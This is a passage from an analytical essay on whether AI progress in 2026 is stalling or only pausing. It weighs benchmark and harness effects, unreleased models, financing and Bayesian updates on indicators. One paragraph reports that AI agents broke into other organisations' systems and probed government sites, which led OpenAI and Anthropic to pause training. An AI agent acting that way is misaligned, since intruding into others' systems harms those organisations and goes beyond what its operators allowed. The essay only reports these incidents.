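There are two reasons not to call this a stall yet. Kahn also notes that some models are getting better at scientific judgement, which has no answer key. And weak progress on such work is hard to distinguish from poor measurement. When Newman claimed that the first reasoning models hadn't improved at tasks without clear answers, a reader of his draft asked how he could know, since performance on them is hard to measure. A better test would have experts compare old and new models' work on the same assignments without knowing which model produced which. If they had no preference after two model generations and a serious effort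 to train for the task, that would be good evidence of a stall in this kind of work.

No publicly known driver since reasoning models is clearly new. AI assistance with research is the best candidate, but it mainly speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is already a driver. It could still have the effect of a new driver. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. For now, pretraining has recovered, so the field doesn't urgently need a replacement for it.

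The leading companies don't appear to be giving up on training either. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and used only 27 percent of it to serve paying customers. The other uses included training, research and free users. If a company decided that larger models were no longer worth it, the share going to these other uses should fall well before the company announced a change of strategy. It is harder to interpret a company moving staff to other architectures, since a sensible company would fund some alternatives even while the current method was working.

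Financing is less secure. AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, and over three months lenders raised the extra interest they demand from the data-centre company CoreWeave by 5.57 percentage points and from Oracle by 1.78. High government bond yields make borrowing more expensive for everyone. A credit squeeze could therefore cause a slowdown even if returns to training had not fallen, and anyone who watched only spending would probably mistake it for a stall.

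### Signals that mislead

Scores on a benchmark level off as it saturates, even if capability keeps rising steadily. In the ECI's formula, a step in capability can raise a score from 88 to 95 percent, and the next step of the same size raises it only to 98.

The test harness, meaning the software and rules around a model during a test, can have a similar effect. WeirdML's strict limits on attempts and tools may be why Epoch AI found no acceleration on it. Switching from a generous harness to a strict one between model generations could make a rising trend look flat. Retesting an old model under the new conditions shows how much of the change comes from the harness.

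Companies can also hide progress by not releasing models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of 1.7 times, and including newer models raised it to 1.9. Outsiders often won't know how many unreleased models a company has.

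OpenAI and Anthropic also deliberately interrupted training in 2026, after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused RL for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

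Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier RL environments. Világgazdaság reported that Anthropic later postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

These pauses slow the release of new models but don't show that the method has reached its limit. At a trend of 14 ECI points a year, six weeks without progress lowers the expected score by about 1.6 points, which is too little to detect in one model's score. A cancelled release can leave the public record flat for much longer. A forecaster can correct for a pause by subtracting the paused weeks from the elapsed time and checking whether the next model's score matches the trend for the time actually spent training. If the score is still clearly below the trend, the shortfall needs another explanation.

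A company with disappointing results could also describe a delay as caution. Világgazdaság points out that slower development may also improve Anthropic's efficiency and please investors. But the evidence from 2026 mostly goes against this suspicion. OpenAI's loss was falling unusually fast, and METR saw Anthropic's unreleased models improving. OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found it more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, which looks more like a problem with the later stages of training than with pretraining.

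### How far to update

Bayes' rule shows how much an indicator should change a forecast. In terms of odds, it is:

$$\frac{P(\text{stall}\mid E)}{P(\text{lull}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{stall})}{P(\text{lull})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{stall})}{P(E\mid \text{lull})}$$

E is the evidence. Suppose progress has clearly slowed, and a forecaster gives a 15 percent chance that it is a stall and 85 percent that it is a lull. An indicator then appears that people would see in 80 percent of stalls and 30 percent of lulls. (These figures are illustrative, because nobody has collected enough cases to estimate them.) The chance of a stall becomes

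$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.3} = 32\%$$

A second indicator with the same rates raises the probability to 56 percent if the two are independent. The forecaster should also update when an indicator fails to appear. If the first one were absent, the probability would fall from 15 percent to about 5 percent.

Two indicators are independent here if, among lulls, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely, and the same holds among stalls. Many AI indicators fail this condition. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the 2024 acceleration on both the ECI and METR's time horizon may come from a shared measurement flaw, in which case neither confirms the other. A slowdown on both could also come from a shared flaw.

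Suppose the first indicator has appeared and the second depends on many of the same tests. The second might then follow the first in 95 percent of stalls but also in 80 percent of lulls, because whatever distorted the first measure has probably distorted the second. The chance of a stall then rises from 32 percent to only 36 percent, instead of 56. If the two indicators measured exactly the same thing, the chance wouldn't rise at all.

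Deliberate pauses weaken the evidence in another way. In a normal year, a long gap between major releases might appear in 80 percent of stalls and 30 percent of lulls. If pauses raise the rate in lulls to 70 percent, seeing such a gap raises a 15 percent probability of a stall to only 17 percent. A forecaster who used the normal rates for 2026 would greatly overestimate the chance of a stall.

Combining indicators from different sources is more useful than combining indicators from the same source, because they are much less likely to share a measurement error. An expert comparison of written work has little in common with OpenAI's loss on its own code, and neither depends directly on what lenders charge. These indicators still aren't fully independent, since the same few companies train all the leading models.

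### What only the laboratories can see

The best evidence of a stall would come from two pretraining runs with the same data and methods, one with ten times the compute of the other. Companies routinely run small versions of this experiment. If the large run's loss was worse than predicted from smaller runs, and the difference persisted after engineers had checked for mistakes, loss would no longer be following the scaling law. To show that scaling had also become less useful in practice, the company would have to give both models the same RL and compare them on useful work. A reader of tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* says that in public comparisons, it is very hard to know what pretraining contributed without access to the base models.

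Companies also know about failed runs that they never announce and how they divide compute between larger models and experiments with other architectures. Outsiders usually learn this years later, if at all.

METR's investigation shows how far outside access currently goes. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did so to avoid helping competitors. METR could still disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. thezvi notes that this material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which someone looking for an approaching stall would want to see. According to Kahn, METR also couldn't publish Anthropic's own assessment of how much progress it was making on fundamental algorithms as opposed to better training methods.

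Even full access might not settle the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at up to 12 times, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A stall could therefore begin without people inside the companies recognising it.

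### The readings in early December 2026

| Indicator | Latest value | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger pretraining run | Mythos Preview far above trend in the spring; OpenAI's loss falling seven times faster since February | A lull that has ended |
| Gain per tenfold compute | 11 ECI points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, with no later public figure | Unknown |
| Several measures over two generations | ECI record rising 14 points a year to September; Anthropic's own index at 1.9 times its earlier pace; METR's horizon beyond its reliable range | No slowdown |
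| Cost of reaching a fixed score | Tokens needed fell about threefold per generation up to GPT-5 | No sign of a stall, but out of date |
| Work that is hard to check | Writing and office work still weak; real tasks lag behind benchmarks | Closest to a stall |
| A new driver | None clearly new since 2024, though pretraining has recovered | Open |
| Spending and staff | Big technology companies' capital spending up 84 percent in the third quarter; borrowing costs rising | No retreat, but financing under strain |

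The 15 percent in the worked example applies only after progress has slowed, and on the public measures it hasn't. These readings are therefore a baseline for AI as a whole, to compare against when a slowdown does come. The question of whether progress has stalled or only lulled already arises for work that is hard to check, but there is too little evidence to answer it.

OpenAI's loss will give one of the earliest dated tests. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, it would fall only from 0.76 in September 2026 to about 0.73 by the end of 2027. If it is still about 0.73 or higher then, despite much more compute and no long pause, the recovery in pretraining will have been a single burst. Anthropic's next generation of models, due to start training in January, will show whether a second company has a similar problem.
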